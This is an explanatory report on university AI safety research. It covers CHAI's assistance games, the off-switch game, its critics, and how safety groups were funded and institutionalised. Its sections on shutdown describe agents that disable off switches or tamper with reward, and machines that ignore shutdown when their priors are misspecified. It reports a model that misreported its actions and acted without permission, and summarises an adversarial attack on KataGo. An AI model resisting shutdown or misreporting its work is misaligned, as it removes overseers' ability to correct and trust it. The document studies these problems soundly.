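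A small example from the paper shows why teaching matters. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values each paperclip at θ, a number between 0 and 1, and each staple at 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would then infer only that the person prefers staples and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 on the first move, the person gains 4.1 on the second. In the best solution to the game, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45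 to 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea in a simulated grid world, with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. In one condition, the demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned where that place was and little else. In the other, an algorithm chose a route that also visited other good areas, and the robot did significantly better than in the first condition when it later acted alone. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment supports the mathematics but provides no evidence about how people teach.

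Computing good play in such games is hard. In a general cooperative game where each player has private information, the difficulty grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. In an assistance game only θ is private, so researchers can treat the two players as one decision-maker with incomplete information, which makes the calculation exponentially easier. The machine then needs nothing from the past except its current probabilities for θ. This shortcut assumes that the person and the machine follow a plan they worked out together in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged is infeasible with real people.

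Later work relaxed some of these restrictions. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) used models from cognitive science in which the person teaches and the machine interprets the person's actions as lessons. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games, including one about cooking from several possible recipes. It showed that treating the cooking task as an assistance game earned more reward than using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The task had three ingredients, and the paper describes alignment in the real world as still far off.

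### The off-switch game

CHAI's best-known result applies the same approach to shutdown. As Bostrom had argued, a very capable machine with almost any fixed objective has a reason to stop people switching it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument, in which shutdown earns zero reward for ever and tampering with the reward signal earns more than twice the best ordinary reward. An agent that only maximises expected reward will therefore not choose shutdown.

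*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what changes if the machine is unsure of its objective. The machine can take a proposed action at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose that, given what the machine knows, the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −8. Switching off is worth 0. The expected values are:

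- act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8
- switch off: 0
- defer to a person who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better by 3.2, which equals the expected harm that the person prevents. The machine leaves the off switch alone without being told to, because the person's decision carries information about whether the action is good.

In general, if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The advantage over the next-best option is the smaller of the expected gain from good actions that the person allows (here 6) and the expected loss from bad actions that the person stops (here 3.2). This theorem is a version of a familiar result in decision theory, that free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse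 off.

But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the value of deferring falls to 6 × (1 − e) − 3.2 × e, or 6 − 9.2e. At an error rate of 10%, it is 5.08. It drops below 2.8, the value of acting at once, when e exceeds 3.2/9.2, or about 35%. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 1.4, and being switched off gives the machine no information about whether the action was good.

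The machine's confidence matters just as much. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.6, acting at once is worth 9.1 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 9.9e, where e is the person's error rate, so the machine does better by acting if the person errs more than about 4% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

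They also studied people who make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

σ² × (average sensitivity of the person's choice to the action's value) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the machine).

The incentive increases with uncertainty and with how reliably the person responds to what is at stake. Strong prior confidence that the action is good or bad reduces it.

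A designer cannot just make the machine as uncertain as possible. A machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants keeps checking with the person when it has enough information to act, and in the simulations this reduced its value to the person. The loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from, which is a concern for systems with a very wide range of actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly concluded that too much certainty makes the machine less likely to defer to a fallible person, while too little makes it inefficient.

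### The case against the off-switch result

Ryan Carey published the most damaging objection within a year, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). The theorem assumes that the machine starts with sensible probabilities over what the person might want. Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the range of possible rewards removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose that, in the example above, the programmer forgot that the action could do harm, so the machine considers only values of +10 and +2. The machine will then calculate that pressing the switch can never help the person, and it will treat any attempt to press it as a mistake.

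This is a serious problem for CHAI, because its research started from the observation that people cannot write down their objectives correctly. People also have to write down, or train into a machine, the list of possible objectives and the probability of each. Carey thought researchers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified component works as intended. He also found difficulties with the simple ways of building such a component into a system that learns values.

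Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had anticipated part of this, listing errors in the machine's model as a subject for future work. They also advised designers to represent uncertainty accurately, which is sound advice but does not guarantee safety. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long survey of research directions, discusses their theorem alongside Carey's counterexamples and describes a balance between a system's performance and confidence that it can still be shut down.

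Another difficulty is that a machine can learn. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the only new information available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that with other sources, a machine might disable the switch, gather evidence and then decide for itself. As its confidence grew, it would tolerate less human error, as in the earlier example, where its tolerance fell from 35% to 4%. A defender of the approach can reply that a machine that knows better than the person should act, as the car should with the toddler, but this holds only if the machine's confidence is justified, and in Carey's cases it is not.

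Other critics doubt that there is anything definite for the machine to learn. Assistance games assume that a person's preferences fit a single reward function, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that some values have no common measure. If someone cannot rank loyalty against honesty, no true reward function exists. The paper also objects to treating how people behave as a standard for how machines should behave. It grants, however, that assistance games handle uncertainty better than rival methods.

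This weakens the theory more than its practical advice. A person without a complete ranking of outcomes may still know that a particular action is unacceptable, and a machine can benefit from asking. Some researchers have also tried to repair the theory. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the machine's problem as interpreting messages from a person with private information, and extends this approach to people who reason imperfectly or cannot compare their options.

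The original games also include only one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) shows that with several people, an impossibility theorem like those in voting theory applies. People who expect the machine to combine their preferences may gain by exaggerating them, which makes their behaviour less reliable evidence of what they want. Refining the one-person game cannot remove this problem, which affects any system that serves the public.

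### Papers, a Go program and lawmakers

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appeared in June 2016, two months before CHAI opened, and *The Off-Switch Game* followed that November. FLI helped fund both. CHAI therefore began with its central ideas largely in place, and much of its later research went in other directions.

According to the *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2023), CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers in the year to April 2023, a healthy output for a group its size. Four students completed PhDs, and two of them stayed in universities. The papers listed under Russell's own name cover reward learning, coordination between agents, probabilistic programming and autonomous weapons, and none has "assistance games" in its title. Some student work stayed closer to the original agenda, including two papers on how a system should learn from several teachers who know different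 things.

The most striking result of that year was an attack on programs that play the board game Go. Researchers from CHAI and elsewhere trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program stronger than any human player. The attacker won more than 97% of its games without playing good Go. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the stones. The trick is simple enough that a strong amateur learned it and beat top programs without a computer's help, though it would not fool a competent human player.

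For Russell, this was evidence that deep learning systems can have severe weaknesses that nobody notices, however well they usually perform. It supports his case for systems whose good behaviour engineers can prove. But the attack is much stronger evidence for the problem than for his solution, since it made no use of assistance games. It also shows that a university group could do important safety research without access to a company's models.

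CHAI also worked on public policy. In the first five months of 2023, Russell met British officials, several American senators or their staff, and negotiators working on the European Union's AI Act, among many others. He also gave evidence on autonomous weapons to a House of Lords committee. CHAI credited him with an important part in getting recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media, onto the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. However, the final Act of 2024 left them off the list.

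Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, co-wrote a brief for a US Supreme Court case about whether platforms are liable for the content they recommend. The brief argued that liability should depend on whether a platform contributed to harm, whatever type of algorithm it used. It was cited in oral argument, but the Court decided the case without settling the question.

The founders of the field had expected philanthropists to start centres like CHAI and governments to take over funding them, but at CHAI that shift had barely begun by 2022. Government grants had supported some of the professors' research from the start, but CHAI held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022, when the NSF paid for 51 people to discuss provably safe AI. Six years after its launch, CHAI still described itself as supported by gifts from independent donors.

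By 2026 CHAI's annual workshop covered AI safety as a whole. Its call for posters suggested fifteen topics, from formal verification to the ethics of AI, listing assistance games and human–AI collaboration together as one topic. Longterm Wiki's *CHAI News & Research Updates* describes recent work on when a system should hand control to an expert, which grew directly out of the off-switch game, and on making language models less likely to flatter their users.

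### Do language models ask?

The companies that built the leading chatbots relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. They did not use assistance games. Their models talk fluently about what a user might want, but are much worse at noticing when they don't know what the user wants and asking.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested this with ambiguous questions, such as "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", which might call for a literal translation or the name of a flower. Models could often recognise that a question was ambiguous when researchers asked them directly, but in ordinary use they rarely expressed any doubt before answering. The paper argues that models learn to hide uncertainty because training does not reliably reward them for expressing it.

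*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) used a planning task closer to CHAI's original games. The models received a person's plan and a robot's goals, which were only some of the person's goals. None asked what else the person wanted. When the researchers then told the models to name all the person's goals, their success varied. An answer counted as correct only if it included every goal and added none. The failure to ask is the more telling result because it did not depend on this strict scoring.

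The same fault can appear in commercial products. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than before on two aspects of safety. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would carry on with a task without asking the user's permission. It sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. In terms of the off-switch game, the model too often acted when it should have deferred.

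Some researchers are now applying assistance games directly to language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a "conversational assistance game", in which the possible preferences are descriptions in ordinary language. The assistant can ask a question, take an action or end the conversation. It chooses by weighing how much it expects an answer to improve its later decisions against the downside of asking, which is the reasoning behind the off-switch theorem.

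The assistant needs a model of how users behave, and the researchers deliberately gave it one that differs from the simulated users in their tests. This is a sensible response to the kind of worry Carey raised, but a slightly wrong model of how people talk is a milder fault than a list of preferences that omits the true one. Simulated users are also easier to help than real ones. Still, language models have removed one of the main obstacles of 2016, when a researcher had to specify every possible preference as a set of numbers.

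### Russell's position in 2026

In early October 2026 Russell gave an interview to The Information, which published it as *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Asked about OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, he said "I think it's about time". InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. People have taken it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want and help them get it, a goal he considers unattainable.

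Most of what the headline presents as a change of heart follows from what Russell's group wrote in 2016. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ended by recommending that engineers put no specific purpose into a machine. It called for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", and Russell now seems less optimistic about convergence. He still thinks that the standard model will fail once powerful systems act in the real world, because people will get exactly what they ask for, like King Midas, who starved. Ten years after CHAI set out to turn the field away from the standard model, its director was still having to argue against it.

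He now puts more emphasis on law. In the same interview he criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow the pace of AI development, and called instead for compulsory government certification before a model goes on sale. He pointed out that passenger aircraft cannot fly without long testing and a safety certificate. A month later he warned about open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that he thinks such models could be powerful enough within a year to help people make biological weapons, and that he suggested manufacturers build a permanent security lock into computer chips.

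Russell still holds the idea CHAI began with. He told the same interviewer that AI systems should remain uncertain about their goals and, when they lack information, should put humanity's interests ahead of an individual user's. This is a harder task than the one in the off-switch game, where only the interests of the person holding the switch are at stake.

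## Which other university programmes were started, and what became of them?

After CHAI, Open Philanthropy gave most of its technical funding to professors who already had labs and to PhD students. The other large institutes, at Cambridge and Oxford, worked mainly on policy, philosophy and forecasting. The largest gift to each, £10 million for Cambridge and up to £13.3 million for Oxford, totalled about $32 million at the exchange rates of the time. The technical grants and fellowships described below total about $17 million, or about $38 million with Open Philanthropy's $20.7 million for CHAI. The comparison is rough, because both institutes also did some technical work and Oxford never spent a large part of its gift.

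### A fifth of a professor's time

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $1,337,600 over four years for Percy Liang, a machine learning professor known for work on language. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on safety, and the grant would also support about three graduate students. He proposed to study systems that resist inputs designed to fool them or know when they are uncertain, ways to verify that machine learning software does what its designers intended, and ways to give a machine its goals in ordinary English. Open Philanthropy made a similar grant of $1,450,016 to Berkeley for Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan to spend about a fifth of their time, with four graduate students, studying how badly specified objectives make robots behave in unintended ways.

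The Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (now Mila) received $2.4 million over four years. Yoshua Bengio's group got $400,000 a year of this, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University shared $200,000 a year. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), these were the amounts the professors said they could use productively, and the institute was already fairly well funded. Bengio's share would have paid for about six PhD students at American prices.

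Bengio had only recently become interested in AI safety, and a student seems to have helped persuade him. In comments on the forum post *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one person recalled that Bengio had been dismissive three years earlier. Another said that David Krueger, then one of Bengio's graduate students, ran safety meetings at the institute and played a significant part in changing his mind.

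These grants avoided the main faults of FLI's. Liang's provided about $334,000 a year, compared with roughly $51,000 for a typical FLI project, and lasted four years, long enough to support a student through most of a doctorate. The professors could also change topics as they learned more. Open Philanthropy funded the Stanford and Montreal plans even though its advisers disagreed with parts of both, because it thought the field was too new for anyone to be sure which directions were best.

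As with FLI's grants, it was hard to tell whether the money was funding anything new, because robustness and uncertainty were already respectable topics in machine learning. Open Philanthropy relied on regular conversations and the prospect of renewal. It warned that it would probably not renew Bengio's grant if he spent half or more of the money on work it did not find promising.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund both programmes. In November 2021 it gave Liang a further $1.5 million over three years, and it later gave Mila another $2 million over two years. Some of the professors also took jobs in industry. Within months of the 2017 grant, Facebook put Pineau in charge of a new lab in Montreal, and DeepMind put Precup in charge of another. Dragan later led safety work at Google DeepMind. Bengio became one of the most prominent scientists warning about AI, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit,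 LawZero, to build safer systems outside the university.

### Forty PhD students

Open Philanthropy also paid students directly. Its AI Fellowship was open to current and incoming PhD students in machine learning who wanted to make the long-term effects of AI a focus of their work. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) advertised up to five years of support, with a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees. Students who already had funding could also apply, because the fellowship was partly meant to create a community. Open Philanthropy planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year.

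According to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), the fellowship's first class had seven members. Open Philanthropy's announcements give the sizes of the 2019 to 2022 classes.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Total award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | $1,135,000 |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | $1,000,000 |
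| 2022 | – | 11 | $1,840,000 |

That makes 40 fellows and $8.6 million. (Good Ventures counts a fifth fellow in 2021 and puts that year's total at $1.3 million.) The average award was about $215,000, which is too little to fund a whole American doctorate, but some fellows were already partway through their degrees.

The number of applicants more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, while the number of winners halved. In 2021 about one applicant in a hundred succeeded, compared with one in eight in FLI's first competition. Many machine learning students were therefore willing to say they cared about the long-term effects of AI. This is weak evidence of commitment, because five years of funding would attract students whatever their interests. But it suggests that the selectors' standards or budget kept the fellowship small, rather than a shortage of candidates. The 2022 class is the latest in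 Open Philanthropy's list of fellowship grants.

One fellow's career went much as the field's founders had hoped. Open Philanthropy chose Aditi Raghunathan in 2018, when she was a second-year student of Liang's working on machine learning systems that stay reliable when someone tries to fool them. She is now a professor at Carnegie Mellon and supervises her own students.

### Groups around one professor

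CHAI also trained future professors. It announced that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the work on assistance games and the off-switch game, would start as an assistant professor at MIT in July 2021. Jaime Fernández Fisac, who works on robots that can reason about their own safety, had joined Princeton the year before. A third graduate, Rohin Shah, went to DeepMind.

Hadfield-Menell leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. Like most technical safety groups at universities, it is a single professor's lab inside an ordinary computer science department. Such a group is cheap to start because the university already pays most of the professor's salary, but fragile because its future depends on what that one person does next.

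At New York University, Sam Bowman started an alignment research group in 2022 and soon took leave to work at Anthropic. Krueger built a group in Cambridge's engineering department from 2021, then returned to Montreal as a professor in 2024. At Toronto, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud both kept their professorships while working on alignment at Anthropic, Duvenaud during a long sabbatical. Carnegie Mellon depends less on one person. Besides Raghunathan, it has Zico Kolter, who studies how to make neural networks resist attack, and Vincent Conitzer, whose lab studies how AI systems might cooperate with one another.

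Clark Barrett, Mykel Kochenderfer and other professors set up the Stanford Center for AI Safety in the late 2010s to bring together existing work on verification, control and explanation. Companies contribute through a membership scheme. Barrett and Kochenderfer had already helped develop a method for proving properties of neural networks, which they tried on a system that warns aircraft of collisions. Their approach comes from aircraft and car engineering rather than from Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence. It gives the centre a wide range of professors and sponsors, but much of its research concerns systems with narrow, well-defined tasks, for which people can write down what "safe" means.

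### Cambridge's two centres

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened at Cambridge in 2012 to study threats to humanity, including AI, disease, climate change and war. Its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been an administrator at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He and his colleagues at CSER proposed a second centre, devoted to AI, and in December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust agreed to give it £10 million over ten years.

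The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened at Cambridge in October 2016, with the philosopher Huw Price as director and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley were partners. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, expected about ten new postdoc posts across the four universities. He hoped the ten-year grant would help make the field one where talented people could expect lasting careers, and said the centre would also seek longer-term funding.

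A million pounds a year left little for each of CFI's many partners. Price describes ten projects in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, most with at least one postdoc. An equal split would have given each project about £100,000 a year. Some projects were technical, such as one on aligning AI with human values. Others dealt with AI's effect on democracy, or with the stories people tell about intelligent machines. Ó hÉigeartaigh had said from the start that CFI's remit would be broader than CSER's concern with catastrophe and superintelligence.

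Both centres survive. In November 2023 Cambridge brought them together with a third, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, in a new institute, according to *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. The institute still listed all three in August 2026. It had 27 academic staff in May 2026, according to Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff*, but few of them do AI safety research in the sense used here. When the institute announced six new assistant professors, two for each centre, their subjects included infectious disease, design for digital health, human consciousness and the social science of AI. The closest to technical safety was Umang Bhatt, who works on making AI systems transparent, fair and accountable.

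### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had the most money of any institute of this kind and the worst relationship with its university. It began in 2005 as a three-year project in the Faculty of Philosophy, with three salaried researchers besides its director, Nick Bostrom. It had around 40 staff at its peak just before the pandemic, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), the institute's final report, written by one of its first researchers.

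Only part of FHI's work was technical. It hired two AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and its staff began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer practitioners who doubted that the subject had any real science in it. Jan Leike, who later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, spent time there. Owain Evans and two junior colleagues helped create a widely used test of whether language models tell the truth. But the largest team studied AI governance, and others worked on pandemics, population ethics and the far future.

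Open Philanthropy became FHI's most important funder. In 2018 it and Good Ventures promised up to £13.3 million, the largest donation in the faculty's history. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), £6 million came up front and the rest was meant for recruiting staff. The remainder therefore depended on FHI's ability to hire, which the faculty controlled.

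In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. It later made occasional exceptions, but people left faster than FHI could replace them. The governance team left in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it did so to escape the faculty's restrictions. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

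Sandberg calls FHI's last years a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. Hiring a senior person from outside philosophy was nearly impossible. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that, during the first wave of Covid-19, a donor offered money to extend a project's forecasts to the whole world. FHI could not get through the process of accepting the money, partly because the project needed outside software engineers.

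University staff had complaints too. Ough reports that they criticised FHI's people for using Gmail instead of university email and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had moved to Cambridge by the time of the freeze, wrote that during his years at FHI it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

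These small offences look like symptoms of a deeper mismatch. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Sandberg accepts in his report that FHI was partly to blame. He writes that it did not invest enough in university politics and several times made serious missteps because its staff misjudged how other parts of the university would take a message.

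Oxford said little in public. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. The university told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision was difficult and thanked the research team. According to Bostrom, it told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. The faculty's chairman declined to speak to Ough, so most of the detailed evidence comes from people who worked at the institute, including its critics.

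Two scandals also damaged FHI near the end. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose planned donations had excited many people there, lost his fortune in late 2022 when his fraud came to light. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended and investigated him, and in August told him that it did not consider him a racist. He says it also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. These events may have contributed to the closure in 2024, but they cannot explain the freeze, which came at least two years before either of them.

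FHI did not fail for lack of money either. Sandberg says that a large part of the £13.3 million went unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then froze it. FHI's employment policy made the freeze more damaging. Because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, FHI gave new researchers contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual people, but it also meant that FHI would lose its researchers within a few years if it could not hire.

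The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future and drew on the ideas of effective altruism, was still open in the same faculty seven months after FHI closed, so the faculty was not hostile to every institute of this type. Ough describes the institute as "less zany" and easier for other academics to recognise as research.

### Buying around the university

Many university groups have had smaller versions of FHI's troubles with hiring and purchasing, though most have never had a fight like FHI's. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the charity that hired engineers for CHAI, exists to deal with these troubles. Andrew Critch, a researcher at CHAI, founded it in 2017. Open Philanthropy funded it that year because universities often had difficulty spending money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support.

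A donor gives money to BERI instead of the university, and BERI employs contractors or buys equipment for the research group to use free of charge. Since the money never enters the university's accounts, its hiring and purchasing procedures do not apply. For example, a Berkeley administrator quoted in BERI's 2017 grant proposal said that BERI sent an event coordinator to a CHAI workshop held outside normal working hours because university staff could not help at short notice.

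By 2023 BERI had provided more than $6 million of support, ranging from software to food and taxis, to groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. Around the start of 2024 it was working with 37 university groups. Jaan Tallinn was its main backer and had given more than $7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. The sums for each group were often small. MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, for instance, received $30,000 over three years, which might cover software and occasional help but not a member of staff.

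In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 people it had helped, from 14 collaborations, about what difference it had made, and 28 replied. On average they said that 35% of the projects it had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have gone ahead more slowly or with more effort. One praised its help with processes that are "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible".

These figures probably overstate how much BERI helped. Half the recipients did not answer, those who did had received free help and might want more, and people are poor judges of what would have happened without it. The figures also don't measure how important the projects were. Even so, the answers fit the evidence from Oxford, where spending a donor's money could take months of work even after it was available and approved.

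Administrative friction is a weaker explanation for the size of the whole field, because every subject at Berkeley or Oxford follows the same purchasing rules, and university machine learning grew enormously under them. The rules do more harm to safety groups, which often want to hire engineers quickly, employ people without the usual qualifications and work across several departments. That helps explain why the governance team left Oxford to become a non-profit, but not why a computer science professor with a standard lab and students would choose a topic other than safety.

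### Who got a permanent post?

The gifts described here paid for projects, students and fixed-term researchers, and none endowed a professorship. Most lasted between two and five years, and the exception was Leverhulme's, which lasted ten.

The most secure jobs came from computer science departments that hired young safety researchers through their normal competitions. Hadfield-Menell, Fisac and Raghunathan all became assistant professors this way. Donors had helped pay for their training or the centres where they studied, and the universities then took on their salaries and would later decide whether to grant tenure. The founders expected the field to establish itself like this, but it produces posts one at a time. A tenured post is also tied to the person rather than the subject, so if a professor of alignment leaves, the department can replace them with an expert in computer vision.

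Cambridge's institute has more posts with academic titles, but some of them are fixed-term. C2D3's *Assistant Professor (CFI) (Fixed Term)*, a 2024 advertisement, offered an initial 12 months, mainly to teach on a master's course in AI ethics. University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Institute for Technology and Humanity vacancies* also lists an assistant professorship in global risk and resilience as fixed-term. Both of CSER's recent recruits hold that title.

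Teaching may nevertheless be the main reason to expect Cambridge's centres to last. CFI runs master's courses, which bring in fees and give the university a reason to keep lecturers when a grant ends. FHI excused its researchers from teaching so that they could think without distraction, so when relations with the faculty broke down, Oxford could close it without cancelling any degrees. It should soon become clear how much CFI's courses protect it, because its ten-year Leverhulme grant ended in the autumn of 2026.

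## How small did academic safety research stay, and by which measure?

AI companies were hiring whole safety teams while universities were adding safety professors one at a time. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough count of safety staff at the leading companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI.

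No university has a safety group anywhere near that size, but universities publish far more safety papers than companies do and may well have more people working on the subject.

### How the company teams grew

When FLI opened its competition in January 2015, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and DeepMind had published little on safety. Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. By 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind both had small safety groups. Together they published the paper that made reinforcement learning from human feedback practical for deep learning, with Paul Christiano, one of FLI's grantees, as first author. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose.

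OpenAI made the most ambitious public promise in July 2023. Its new Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that date. Because that amount was fixed, the team's share of OpenAI's total compute would have shrunk as the company acquired more chips, falling to 5% if the total quadrupled.

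The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike went to Anthropic. As he left, he criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025) and said his team had struggled to get compute. People familiar with its work told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never delivered the promised 20%.

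In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16 since the start of the year. Members of Google DeepMind's equivalent team reported the same month that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, so it had nearly doubled in under two years.

Hiring is unlikely to explain most of the difference between Kokotajlo's count of 16 safety researchers at OpenAI in August 2024 and Olson's count of 200 in March 2026. Kokotajlo counted only people concerned with AGI, and Olson probably used a wider category. Mentat complains that Olson's total of 373 has no clear definition of safety work and adds an xAI team of two or three people to OpenAI's 200 as if they were comparable. Subtracting the OpenAI and xAI figures leaves about 170 people at Google DeepMind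 and Anthropic together.

The count may include staff who keep products within the rules but do no research, and it may leave out product engineers who train models to behave well. But even if it is too high by half, OpenAI alone would have about 100 safety staff, several times as many as CHAI has researchers and fellows.

### Universities publish more papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers published from January 2020 to March 2025 by six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington) and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The study used keywords and a language model to identify papers on safety and reliability, and found 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

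These totals count a paper in full even if only one of its authors works at the institution. Strauss and colleagues therefore also divided credit for each paper among its authors. Suppose a paper has 100 citations and ten authors, two at Stanford, three at Anthropic and five elsewhere. Stanford gets 0.2 of a paper and 20 citations, Anthropic gets 0.3 of a paper and 30 citations, and the comparison leaves out the rest. The universities still lead on this count, by 438 to 255, though Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any single university.

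| January 2020 to March 2025 | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 |
| The same, divided among authors | 438 | 255 |
| All generative AI papers, divided among authors | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations to all generative AI papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

The comparison probably understates the universities' lead. The sample includes most of the leading Western AI developers but leaves out Oxford, Cambridge, Toronto, Montreal and every university in China. It also only covers papers that use a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, which excludes most research on assistance games and probably CHAI's attack on Go programs. The average university in the sample published about 25 safety papers a year across all its departments, fewer than CHAI's students alone published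 in the year to April 2023.

The rule for authors with two employers can also favour companies. Strauss and colleagues gave each author one affiliation, choosing an institution in their sample if the author listed one. Toronto is not in the sample, so a paper on which Roger Grosse or David Duvenaud listed both Toronto and Anthropic would count as Anthropic's alone.

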